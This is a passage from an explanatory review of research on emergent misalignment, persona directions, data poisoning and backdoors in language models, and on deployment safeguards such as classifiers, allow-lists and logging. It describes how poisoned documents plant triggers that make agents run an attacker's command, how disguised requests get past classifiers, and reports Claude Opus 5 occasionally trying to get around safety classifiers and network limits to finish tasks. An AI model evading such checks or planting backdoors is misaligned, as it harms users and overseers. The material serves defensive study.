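Human-written answers to real questions make a fairer test. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry questions from Stack Overflow data, once with the answers readers rated highest and once with those they rated lowest. Both datasets caused broad misalignment, and the lowest-rated answers caused more. Human writing can therefore have this effect, so the web documents more likely failed because of their format than because people wrote them. But it is hard to attribute the misalignment from the highest-rated answers to a malicious character. Fine-tuning on almost any new material can make a model partly forget its earlier training, and some of what researchers measure as emergent misalignment may be such forgetting.

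Nobody has yet pretrained a model without stories of villains to see whether the malicious features still form. The nearest evidence concerns when character traits emerge in training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that correspond to these traits in successive versions of OLMo 3, a model with public training data, saved during pretraining. The directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. They changed somewhat after that, but directions taken from very early versions could still steer the finished assistant.

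### Removing the character during fine-tuning

Nadaf located the malicious character in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any bad training. The model processed the same response twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, any difference in the activations had to come from the description. Across four unrelated subjects, including code, these differences lay in largely the same few directions out of 5,120. The overlap was about 650 times what chance would produce.

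A set of directions like this is called a subspace. To remove it, Nadaf subtracted from the activations whatever part of them lay along its directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$, which are at right angles to each other and have length 1:

$$h' = h - \sum_{j=1}^{k} (v_j \cdot h)\, v_j$$

Nadaf removed the persona subspace throughout fine-tuning on harmful advice by setting the component in that subspace to zero, whereas steering adds a fixed amount. This reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to the original model, without any fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, while adding a random direction produced none.

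Preventing the misalignment also stopped the model from learning to give the harmful advice, and its success at that task fell from 90% to zero. A defender might welcome this, but it makes the result harder to interpret. The subspace may carry a general ability to play any reckless adviser, rather than a specific mechanism that turns a narrow fault into a broad one. Removing the subspace later, while an already misaligned model was answering, cut the misalignment by only about a third, so either the fine-tuned model had other ways of expressing it or the operation was too weak.

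Nadaf studied one model that had already been post-trained, so post-training could have created the subspace. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, offer some evidence that it comes from pretraining. They took a similar direction from one model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. The second model gave misaligned answers 2.8% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small but consistent with a pretraining origin.

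Their other results make a simple defence look unlikely. After they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned if they had trained small adapters and 0.3% if they had adjusted all the weights. They also tried steering models away from the malicious direction during training on bad medical advice. Misalignment rose from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-weight model and from about 24% to 50% in one with 7 billion. According to Nadaf, their explanation is that training adjusts the weights to compensate for the constant subtraction of that direction. The adjustment presumably remains once the steering stops.

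Changing the data worked better. In inoculation, a developer adds text to the training prompts that explains the bad behaviour, such as an instruction to write insecure code. The bad answer is then no longer a sign that the assistant is malicious, just as in the security-course control. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, inoculation reduced misalignment from 4.75% to 0.0%. However, developers can only do this with data they know is bad. Nadaf also cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which the misalignment still appeared in response to particular prompts, where general tests would miss it.

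### The rival account: persona-model collapse

In these accounts, training puts a worse character in the assistant's place and leaves the model's other characters unchanged. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that bad training also damages the model's general ability to represent characters. If only the assistant had changed, a misaligned model should still play a kindly schoolteacher well.

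In one study, four large models each played 100 characters, and each character rated 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5, ten times. The study compared the original models with copies fine-tuned on secure or insecure code. Fine-tuning on insecure code made the ratings more extreme. GPT-4o's characters chose 0 or 5 in 19% of their answers before fine-tuning, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. The characters also became less consistent. A measure of how closely a character's repeated answers agreed fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code.

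The models did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge, so they had not simply become less capable. Costa and Vicente also examined the activations of one model, Qwen3-235B. After training on insecure code, its activations for 1,000 different characters varied along fewer directions than before, most clearly in the last layers. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, the misaligned models' answers also differed markedly from those of the original models playing toxic characters. If the misaligned models had merely switched to such a character, their answers should have been more similar.

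Fine-tuning on secure code also causes large changes, which weakens this account, because much of the inconsistency must come from fine-tuning on a narrow task, whether or not the data is bad. Costa and Vicente propose collapse as an addition to the selection of a worse character, and the two explanations are easy to combine. When Vetter and colleagues used steering to make misaligned models behave well again, the models gave as many incoherent answers as before. Steering may have restored the assistant's role without repairing the damage to the model's set of characters.

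### Pretraining on text about AI behaviour

A chatbot is an AI system, so what pretraining text says about AI systems may shape its character more directly than stories about human villains do. The web has many novels in which computers turn on their makers, and many technical articles about how real systems might deceive their developers. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the influence of such text by pretraining four models with 6.9 billion weights each on about 550 billion tokens.

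The first model trained on ordinary data. For the second, the researchers used a list of keywords to remove about 9% of the documents, including most text about AI and text about other intelligent non-human beings that behave badly. The third and fourth models trained on ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision. The system makes the harmful choice in the third model's documents and the good choice in the fourth model's. The synthetic documents imitated news reports, research papers, textbooks and science fiction.

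The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the system's own goals. Tice and colleagues wrote synthetic documents about the scenarios drawn from articles and podcasts, but not about those drawn from a textbook. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

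| Pretraining data | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from the textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Harmful AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model had only a weak preference for the good action, and the added bad examples could not make it much worse. The good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to the textbook scenarios, so the model had not just memorised the right answers. However, the same AI model wrote both sets of scenarios, and they cover similar themes.

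The advantage survived post-training. When both models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training worked almost as well as adding them throughout, so trying the method takes little compute. The method lowered scores on seven tests of ability by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points.

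Choosing between two written options is very different from acting well over a long task with real tools, which models of this size can't do. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind and used simpler post-training than commercial developers do. GPT-5.2, a commercial model, chose the misaligned action in fewer than 1% of the scenarios, so thorough post-training may already handle cases this easy.

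A drawback of removing text about AI is that a model that has never encountered the idea of an AI system deceiving its developers may not recognise deception when it matters. For example, a model may discover during reinforcement learning that it can get a high score by cheating. If it knows nothing about such cheating or why developers object to it, it is less able to correct itself. Such a model would also be of little use to people who study AI risk.

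Tice and colleagues largely accept this. They write that their filtered model is probably ignorant of the relevant considerations, and they favour adding good examples over removing bad ones. In many of their documents, an AI considers the harmful action and then rejects it, so the model learns about the danger together with a good response to it. Their results support this choice, since adding the filter to the good examples hardly improved the results. They would still filter some text, such as detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching.

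Tice and colleagues fine-tuned each of the four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Every combination of model and dataset produced emergent misalignment, with broadly misaligned answers. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model pretrained on good examples recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. The persona hypothesis may explain this. The good examples changed the model's predictions of how an AI assistant behaves, but its pretraining data, like the filtered data, still contained many examples of human swindlers, tyrants and quacks. Fine-tuning on bad advice could lead the model to imitate any of them.

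## Hidden triggers planted in training data

The harmful patterns described so far can get into a model without anyone intending it. In data poisoning, someone deliberately places harmful examples in the training data. The usual aim is a backdoor, where the model behaves normally unless the input contains a certain trigger. The trigger may be a meaningless string of characters, a name or a whole category of ordinary text.

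Next-token prediction makes language models vulnerable to this kind of attack. Suppose a strange string appears in the training data only in an attacker's documents, where the same sentence always follows it. The model reduces its loss on those documents by learning to predict that sentence after the string. Its loss on everything else can stay the same, because no other document contains the string. Billions of pages of good text may therefore do little to correct the association.

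### What the attacker controls

An attacker who can only publish text on the web has the least control. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that such an attacker can add documents with any content to the pretraining data, up to 0.1% of all tokens, but can't influence anything else. The attacker doesn't know the model's design, the rest of the data, the post-training, or the finished agent's tools and instructions. But the attack needs no special access. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out that "almost anyone can create this content".

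Other attackers have more control. Someone who works for a contractor that writes example answers can poison the post-training data, which is a much smaller collection. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model and shares it for download controls all of the added training and can check that the backdoor works before uploading the model.

A backdoor has to work when the trigger is present and stay hidden otherwise, because a model that misbehaved too readily would probably fail its developer's checks and never reach users. Researchers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of trials with the trigger in which the model does what the attacker wanted. They also check how often the model does this without the trigger or with a similar-looking string, and whether it still does well on ordinary tests.

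### How many documents an attacker needs

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023) that outsiders could alter datasets that developers use. An attacker can buy expired domains on a dataset's list of web addresses, or edit Wikipedia shortly before one of its regular snapshots. The snapshot keeps the edit even if a volunteer reverses it minutes later. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues cite the 2023 paper's estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset.

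In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Yiming Zhang and colleagues poisoned a smaller share, 0.1%, of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion weights to plant backdoors with several aims. One backdoor, which made the model write gibberish, survived post-training on example answers and human preferences.

Larger models train on more text, so an attacker who needed to poison a fixed share of it would have to write more poisoned text for larger models. Souly and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on that share. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, each on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random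 points in the data, and they ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger. To detect it, the researchers compared the perplexity of the text that a model wrote with and without the trigger. Perplexity is the exponential of the next-token loss:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

A perplexity of 50 corresponds to choosing among 50 equally likely tokens at every step. The researchers counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was noticeably worse by that point. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

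A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contained

$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

The 250 poisoned documents contained 420,000 tokens, about 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. If the attack had required 0.1% of the training data, the attacker would have had to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's data, more than 20 times their share of the largest model's, but the attack worked about equally well on both.

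One reason may be that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution. Another may be that the trigger is rare, so additional clean text contains no examples of what should follow it.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They planted it by resuming the pretraining of Pythia 6.9B from the halfway point. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. All versions of the backdoor worked almost perfectly at first, then slowly weakened when training continued on clean data only. How fast they weakened depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the data.

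Producing gibberish is easy to teach a model and fairly harmless. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits its conclusion to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The 72 models also had no post-training, so the study did not show whether a backdoor planted with 250 documents could survive until the model reaches users.

### Agents that run an attacker's command

Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour and continued the experiment through post-training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. They then turned each model into an agent that carries out a user's requests by writing commands for the computer to run. The backdoor was a fixed command that would let the attacker run any program on the user's machine and change that program later without altering the model.

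The researchers poisoned only the pretraining data. In post-training, which used clean data, the models first learned from about 143,000 example answers, roughly half of them about commands. They then trained on pairs of better and worse answers to safety questions, and finally on 200 command tasks that a program could check.

The study compared two triggers. One was a rare string that doesn't occur in normal text, so an attacker would have to plant it somewhere the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other was a kind of everyday text that can appear in a user's own request, so the attacker doesn't need to do anything after the model is released. The table shows the attack success rates after all post-training, averaged over three training runs.

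| Model size | Everyday trigger, at least one hit in 32 samples | Everyday trigger, single sample | Rare trigger, at least one hit in 32 samples | Rare trigger, single sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues mainly report the share of about 1,000 prompts for which at least one of the agent's 32 answers contained the attacker's command. They argue that this is the right measure because a popular agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. For a user who makes one request, the relevant figure is the rate for a single answer, which was still about one in two in the largest model.

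If every prompt had the same probability $q$ of a hit, the chance of at least one hit in 32 samples would be $1-(1-q)^{32}$. For the middle-sized model, where $q = 10.9\%$, that is about 97.5%, but the measured rate was 51.9%. The hits must therefore have been concentrated on certain prompts and training runs. The three runs at this size differed only in their random seed, yet their rates ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. At 4 billion weights, the rates ranged from 87.9% to 96.7%.

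The backdoor stayed hidden in ordinary use. On a clean test set of 300 command tasks, the poisoned agents produced the attacker's command in 0.0% of samples at every model size and after every stage of post-training. They also did about as well as unpoisoned models on tests of ability. For example, the poisoned base models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on five standard tests, while the clean model of that size averaged 58.3%.

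The controls are less complete for the everyday trigger. Its test prompts were requests to set up a computer system, where downloading and running a program is fairly natural. The rare trigger was tested with unrelated tasks, and the researchers excluded requests for downloads or installations. This difference may explain part of the large gap between the two triggers. The poison certainly caused the behaviour, because clean models never produced the attacker's command on any prompt. But the published controls don't include the same setup requests without the everyday trigger, a comparison that would show how precisely the poisoned models respond to it.

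### Why post-training did not remove the backdoor

Clean post-training made the backdoor more effective. With the everyday trigger, the largest model's rate for 32 samples rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after the example answers, then stayed near that level, at 91.3% after the preference pairs and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues attribute the jump to the conversation format. In their account, the base model hadn't yet learned to act as an agent, and once it had, it could also act on what the poison had taught it.

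They tried two kinds of poison. One was sample conversations in which an assistant responds to the trigger with the attacker's command. The other was ordinary prose that stated the connection between the trigger and the command as a fact. With the everyday trigger, the prose reached 92.7% in the largest model, and the conversations reached 3.2%. The table above gives the results for prose.

The researchers suggest that the conversations teach a habit, which later conversations can overwrite, while prose teaches something more like a belief. Post-training teaches the model how to use commands without contradicting that belief. Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights for a similar reason. The model also generalised, as examples of the everyday trigger that were missing from the poison worked as well as those it contained. The persistence of poisoned prose is bad for defenders,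 because a filter can recognise a fake conversation more easily than a false statement in a technical document.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, had already shown that post-training is a poor remedy for backdoors. The researchers deliberately fine-tuned backdoors into models and found that the backdoors survived safety training, and were more likely to do so in larger models. They controlled the fine-tuning, which an outsider who posts text on the web can't do.

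### What the smallest doses achieved

Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poisoned data on the largest model, using the rare trigger and one training run per amount. The smallest amount was 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, or about 500,000 tokens. This is close to the 420,000 tokens in the gibberish experiment, but it was spread over 2,500 short documents instead of 250 long ones.

| Experiment | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Share of the data | Result |
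|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, 13 billion weights, no post-training | 250 | 420,000 | 0.00016% | Attack succeeded |
| Attacker's command, 4 billion weights, after post-training | 2,500 | about 500,000 | 0.0005% | Hit in 32 samples on 1.4% of prompts |
| The same | 50,000 | about 10 million | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| The same | about 500,000 | about 100 million | 0.1% | 20.0% |

The 1.4% rate means that for 14 of the 1,000 prompts, the agent produced the command at least once in 32 samples. The rate for single samples was 0.07%. The agent never produced the command on these tasks without the trigger, so some trace of the backdoor had survived. Using 20 times as much poisoned data gave a slightly lower rate, which shows how much chance affects such small numbers.

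With 250 documents, all five of their runs scored 0%, including one with the everyday trigger at 4 billion weights. So the number of documents that is enough for gibberish is not enough for this command after post-training. However, the 250 documents in these runs were much shorter than those used for gibberish and contained only about 50,000 tokens. Separating these causes would require a comparison with the same number of tokens, the same behaviour and the same post-training.

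These runs also cast some doubt on the rule that only the number of documents matters. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, a model with 1.7 billion weights and 40 billion tokens of data reached 20.8%, but the 4-billion model, with 100 billion tokens, reached only 0.8%. Single runs vary so much that the difference could be chance, but it could also mean that harder behaviours are more sensitive to dilution than gibberish is.

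### How clean data can strengthen a poison

Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data made little difference if the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues reported cases in which adding clean data made the poison stronger. They named the effect after homeopathy, a pseudoscience whose followers believe that diluting a remedy makes it more powerful.

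In the main experiment, researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, to answer only in German and then had it continue lists of numbers. Every prompt included the same first name, which served as the trigger. The answers contained only numbers, so a reader would have found no German in them. But a model's outputs can carry statistical traces of its other habits, and a copy of the same model trained on those outputs can pick up such a habit, an effect called subliminal learning.

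A student model trained on 5,000 of these poisoned lists never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 clean lists, which the original model had written for users with other names or no name. The new student answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt contained the trigger name, and never when it didn't. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps still produced no German, so the longer training wasn't the cause.

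With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest, at 58.7%, when 30% of the lists were poisoned. It was absent when none or all of them were poisoned.

The explanation is that a model trained only on poison can't tell what the German habit belongs to. Every poisoned example contains both the trigger name and the task of continuing a list. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a ridge regression, a statistical method that fits the data while keeping its coefficients small. Let $t$ be how much of the habit the model attaches to the task, and $g$ how much it attaches to the trigger. With $n_p$ poisoned examples and $n_c$ clean ones that differ only in lacking the trigger and the habit, training in effect minimises

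$$n_p(1-t-g)^2 + n_c\,t^2 + a\,t^2 + c\,g^2$$

The first term is small if task and trigger together account for the habit, and the second is small if the task alone doesn't produce it. The last two terms are the penalty for moving away from the original model. The researchers assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$, because the task affects the whole prompt and answer, while the trigger is only one name. It therefore takes a smaller change to attach the habit to the task. The minimum is at

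$$g = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a+n_c}}$$

With the paper's illustrative values, $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, training on 5,000 poisoned examples alone gives $g = 0.03$ and $t = 0.96$. The model ties the habit of writing in German almost entirely to continuing lists, so the trigger name has hardly any effect in an ordinary question. Adding 100,000 clean examples changes $g$ to 0.76 and $t$ to 0.01. Because the clean examples include lists that don't continue in German, the model now ties the habit mostly to the name.

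The closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72.0% is little evidence for the formula, because the researchers chose the constants for illustration. The formula correctly predicts that the clean data must resemble the poison. When the researchers replaced the clean lists with general instructions and answers, the student never answered in German. The formula also predicts a minimum number of poisoned examples, which was about 500 in this experiment. But it can't explain why another model, Gemma 3 4B, learned the habit from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones.

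The effect also occurs without subliminal learning. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on answers that cheat on a task's grading, with an instruction that asked for such behaviour. This technique, called inoculation, had reduced emergent misalignment in earlier experiments. After training on the cheating examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned when the instruction was present, compared with 4.3% before training. After training on a set of the same size with 20% cheating examples and 80% clean ones, the rate was 15.7% with the instruction and 4.5% without it. The instruction had become a trigger, so a test that left it out would have missed the problem.

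A developer that buys several datasets might fine-tune a small model on each and accept those that do no harm. These results show that a dataset can pass this check and still become harmful when mixed with others of the same kind. The experiments used small models and poison that the researchers constructed, and nearly all of them trained only small adapters. Nobody has tested the effect in pretraining, where the clean data is far more varied.

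### Poisoned post-training data and checkpoints

An attacker who targets post-training has a smaller dataset to influence, and that dataset directly teaches the model how to answer. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned examples made a model treat chosen phrases as negative. In their own experiments, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly affected the attack, and the model still refused harmful requests when there was no trigger. They got similar results when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API.

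Poisoning people's ratings seems to be harder. In work by Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr, cited by Clarke and colleagues, an attacker had to control about 5% of the preference data to plant a backdoor that made a model comply with any harmful request. The ratings train a reward model, which is then used to train the assistant, so the poison has to corrupt the reward model first.

An attacker can avoid all these obstacles by distributing a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights. In the Microsoft report *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (2026) studies backdoors in two small open-weight models running inside popular coding-agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex.

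Attackers can poison a checkpoint without any training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that its researchers turned a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, which are small computing units inside the model. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, the altered agent executes an attacker's command when it encounters the trigger. Inspecting the training data could not reveal such a backdoor, because the edit involves no data. Microsoft also found that frontier agents can detect these edits as anomalies in the weights.

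In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues count more than 9,000 altered models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse. Individuals uploaded most of them, and users have downloaded some of them millions of times. These models are supposed to differ from the originals, so a difference in the weights doesn't by itself reveal a backdoor. The count shows how much opportunity attackers have, but it isn't evidence that any of these models has a backdoor.

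### How likely an attack on a frontier developer is

Planting a few hundred documents on the web takes little effort, and a frontier developer can't read all the text it collects. If the number of documents needed stays constant, collecting more data makes the attack easier. Hu and colleagues found that the attack succeeded more often on larger models, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. This is a long extrapolation from models with at most 4 billion weights, and they acknowledge that they couldn't test this prediction.

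The main uncertainty is how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Suppose a frontier model trains on 11 trillion tokens. If an attacker must poison 0.1% of them to control an agent reliably, that is 11 billion tokens, or about 55 million documents as short as those in the experiment. If success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share, half a million might be enough. That would still be a large campaign, but a government or a well-organised group could generate the documents with a language model.

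An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Both pretraining experiments inserted the poison directly, after the point where a developer would filter the text. Ordinary quality filters would probably remove many pages of gibberish, and removing duplicates would reduce the amount of repeated poison. Varied, well-written prose is more likely to get through. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Graf and colleagues that found poisoned content can enter realistic processing of web crawls. Altering several percent of Wikipedia would be much riskier for an attacker, because its editors would notice and developers could discard the snapshot.

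Commercial post-training is also far more extensive than 200 command tasks, and developers increasingly add a stage of carefully selected data between pretraining and post-training. Nobody has published a test of whether a backdoor survives both stages. The attacker must prepare everything long before the model's release without being able to test it, and must keep control of any address written into the poisoned data until the release.

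Most criminals have easier options than planting a backdoor in training data. They can plant instructions on a page that an agent will read, or register a package under a name that models invent, and see results within days. A backdoor with a rare trigger still requires planting text where the agent will read it, although a meaningless string may get past a filter that looks for malicious instructions. An everyday trigger doesn't need planting, but it would affect many users at once, which makes discovery more likely, and limits on what the agent may do could block the command it triggers.

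TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who want to make chatbots useless. A backdoor with a rare trigger wouldn't achieve this, because ordinary users would never type the trigger, and making a model worse in general should take far more poisoned data. A state that wants access to one organisation has more reason to be patient, and an everyday trigger that occurs mainly in that organisation's files would suit it.

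On this evidence, an outsider could plausibly plant a simple nuisance behavior in a frontier model through its pretraining data, but reliable control of a commercial agent looks much less likely. Poisoned fine-tuning data and checkpoints are a more immediate risk, especially for companies that adapt open-weight models from sources they haven't checked. None of these studies reports a real backdoor in a frontier developer's model, but this is only weak reassurance. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, so a developer that doesn't search for a backdoor is unlikely to find one.

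## What safeguards around the model catch and what they miss

A company that builds on someone else's model usually can't correct what the model has learned, but it can control who uses the model, what text goes in and out, and what the output can do to other systems. Model developers rely on these controls too. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026), a survey of current practice, lists monitoring and access control alongside filtered pretraining data, post-training and tests before release.

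### Before the model answers

Access control is the first safeguard applied to a request. It determines who may use the model and which version they get, based on facts about the person, such as an account or an employer. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for selected defenders of critical software. For selected life scientists, it planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

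Access control screens people before anyone knows what they will ask or how the model will answer. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025. All of them had passed access control, although the figure covers every kind of violation. Access control also doesn't protect honest users from a model's faults, such as programmers who get insecure code from a coding assistant, because they are people the company wants to admit.

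The input classifier runs next. It is a separate, usually smaller model that estimates how likely the request is to belong to a forbidden category. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the application can block the request or handle it another way. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open-weight classifier, also outputs the category and a confidence score, so an application can, for example, block a clear request for help with a cyberattack but pass a doubtful request for medical advice to a larger classifier or a person. Anthropic hands flagged Fable requests to a less capable model and tells the user.

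An input classifier checks only the request. Attackers have hidden a harmful question by scattering pieces of it through a long harmless text and having the model reassemble them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls this a reconstruction attack. Often the request contains nothing harmful to detect. For example, "Write a login page" is a harmless request even if the model answers it with flawed code. A trigger planted in the training data can look just as harmless when it appears in a request.

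The application then adds the system prompt, a fixed text that states the model's task and limits. This can improve what honest users get. In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, a one-sentence request for secure code nearly doubled GPT-5.6-Sol's score. But a system prompt can't block anything, because the model processes it together with the user's text, and whether the model follows it depends on the same weights that contain the harmful patterns.

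### Checking the answer

An output classifier reads what the model wrote, so it can stop a harmful answer no matter how the user prompted it. The output classifier in an older Anthropic system read the answer without the request, and testers got past it by having the model replace sensitive terms with harmless ones, so that the answer made sense only alongside the request. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads both together. It checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes and can stop the answer before it is finished.

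Disguising a request or an answer also makes the model less capable. One such attack cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. This difference is worrying because it suggests that a better disguise would weaken the model less.

To save computing power, the researchers added a linear probe, which works from the main model's activations instead of its text. From the activations $h_t$ at token $t$, the probe computes a score and turns it into a probability of harm:

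$$z_t = w \cdot h_t + b, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

Training sets the numbers $w$ and $b$. It uses the average score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't condemn a whole answer. The probe costs almost nothing because the main model has to compute the activations anyway. In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier. The final score for these exchanges is

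$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 0.75, a probability of about 68%. The two tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone.

An output classifier detects only the subjects it was trained to detect. The classifiers in this study look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and would not flag an unsafe database command. A code scanner may find the command, though not reliably, and a filter for memorised text can miss near copies. Prejudice is even harder to catch, because it shows only when someone compares the model's decisions on many applicants.

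### Limits on tools and network

If a coding assistant only displays code, a programmer can check it before running it. An agent runs commands itself, so the company also needs to limit what the agent can do. A network allow-list names the addresses that the agent's computer may contact, and a program outside the model blocks every other connection. If a planted trigger makes the agent fetch a script from an attacker's server that isn't on the list, the download fails, whatever the trigger was and however the model learned the command.

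A package allow-list stops a coding agent from installing packages whose names the model invented. The company keeps its own registry of approved packages, and the agent's computer can't install from anywhere else. An invented name won't be in that registry, even if an attacker has published a package under it elsewhere. However, programmers have to wait while somebody reviews new packages.

Both lists have gaps. If the network list includes a site where anyone can upload files, an attacker can put the script there. An approved package can turn malicious in a later version, so the company should approve particular versions. Neither list stops an agent from deleting files it has permission to edit, or from writing an unsafe database command. Ordinary precautions can limit the damage from an unsafe command. For example, if the finished program's database account can read only the product catalogue,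 an attacker who exploits the command can't read customers' addresses.

These limits must also hold against the agent itself. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Claude Opus 5, it caught the model occasionally trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, trying to access a service illegitimately. The model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases. They made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, which could still mean almost 100 in a million.

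### Logging

Logging records requests, answers and actions for later review. Logs make it possible to connect events across conversations, which the other layers usually can't do, but often only after the harm is done. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it required all traffic on its strongest models to be stored for 30 days, partly to detect attacks that extend over many requests. In September it changed this requirement for business customers. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reports that automated monitoring runs on the customers' own cloud systems instead.

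Monitoring finds misuse. A threat report by Anthropic (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and the company says it blocked all the malicious activity it identified (Associated Press, 2026). The report can't include cases that monitoring missed.

Several layers can also fail together. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an eleven-month failure that ended in April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through human feedback platforms where the bioweapon classifiers weren't running. A setting meant for internal use had switched off blocking and logging of flagged traffic. Access control was also weak, because many of the outside firms that vetted these people screened them inadequately.

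Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing, which left 62. The harm was therefore probably small, but the case undermines the common practice of multiplying the miss rates of separate safeguards. Three layers that each miss one attack in ten would together miss only one in a thousand if they were independent, but they aren't independent if a single setting can turn off two of them.

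### Harmful answers from harmless parts

Could a filter that never malfunctions stop every harmful answer? Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that it can't. In what they call a mosaic attack, the user splits a forbidden text $w$ into parts and asks for each in a separate conversation:

$$w = S(e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n)$$

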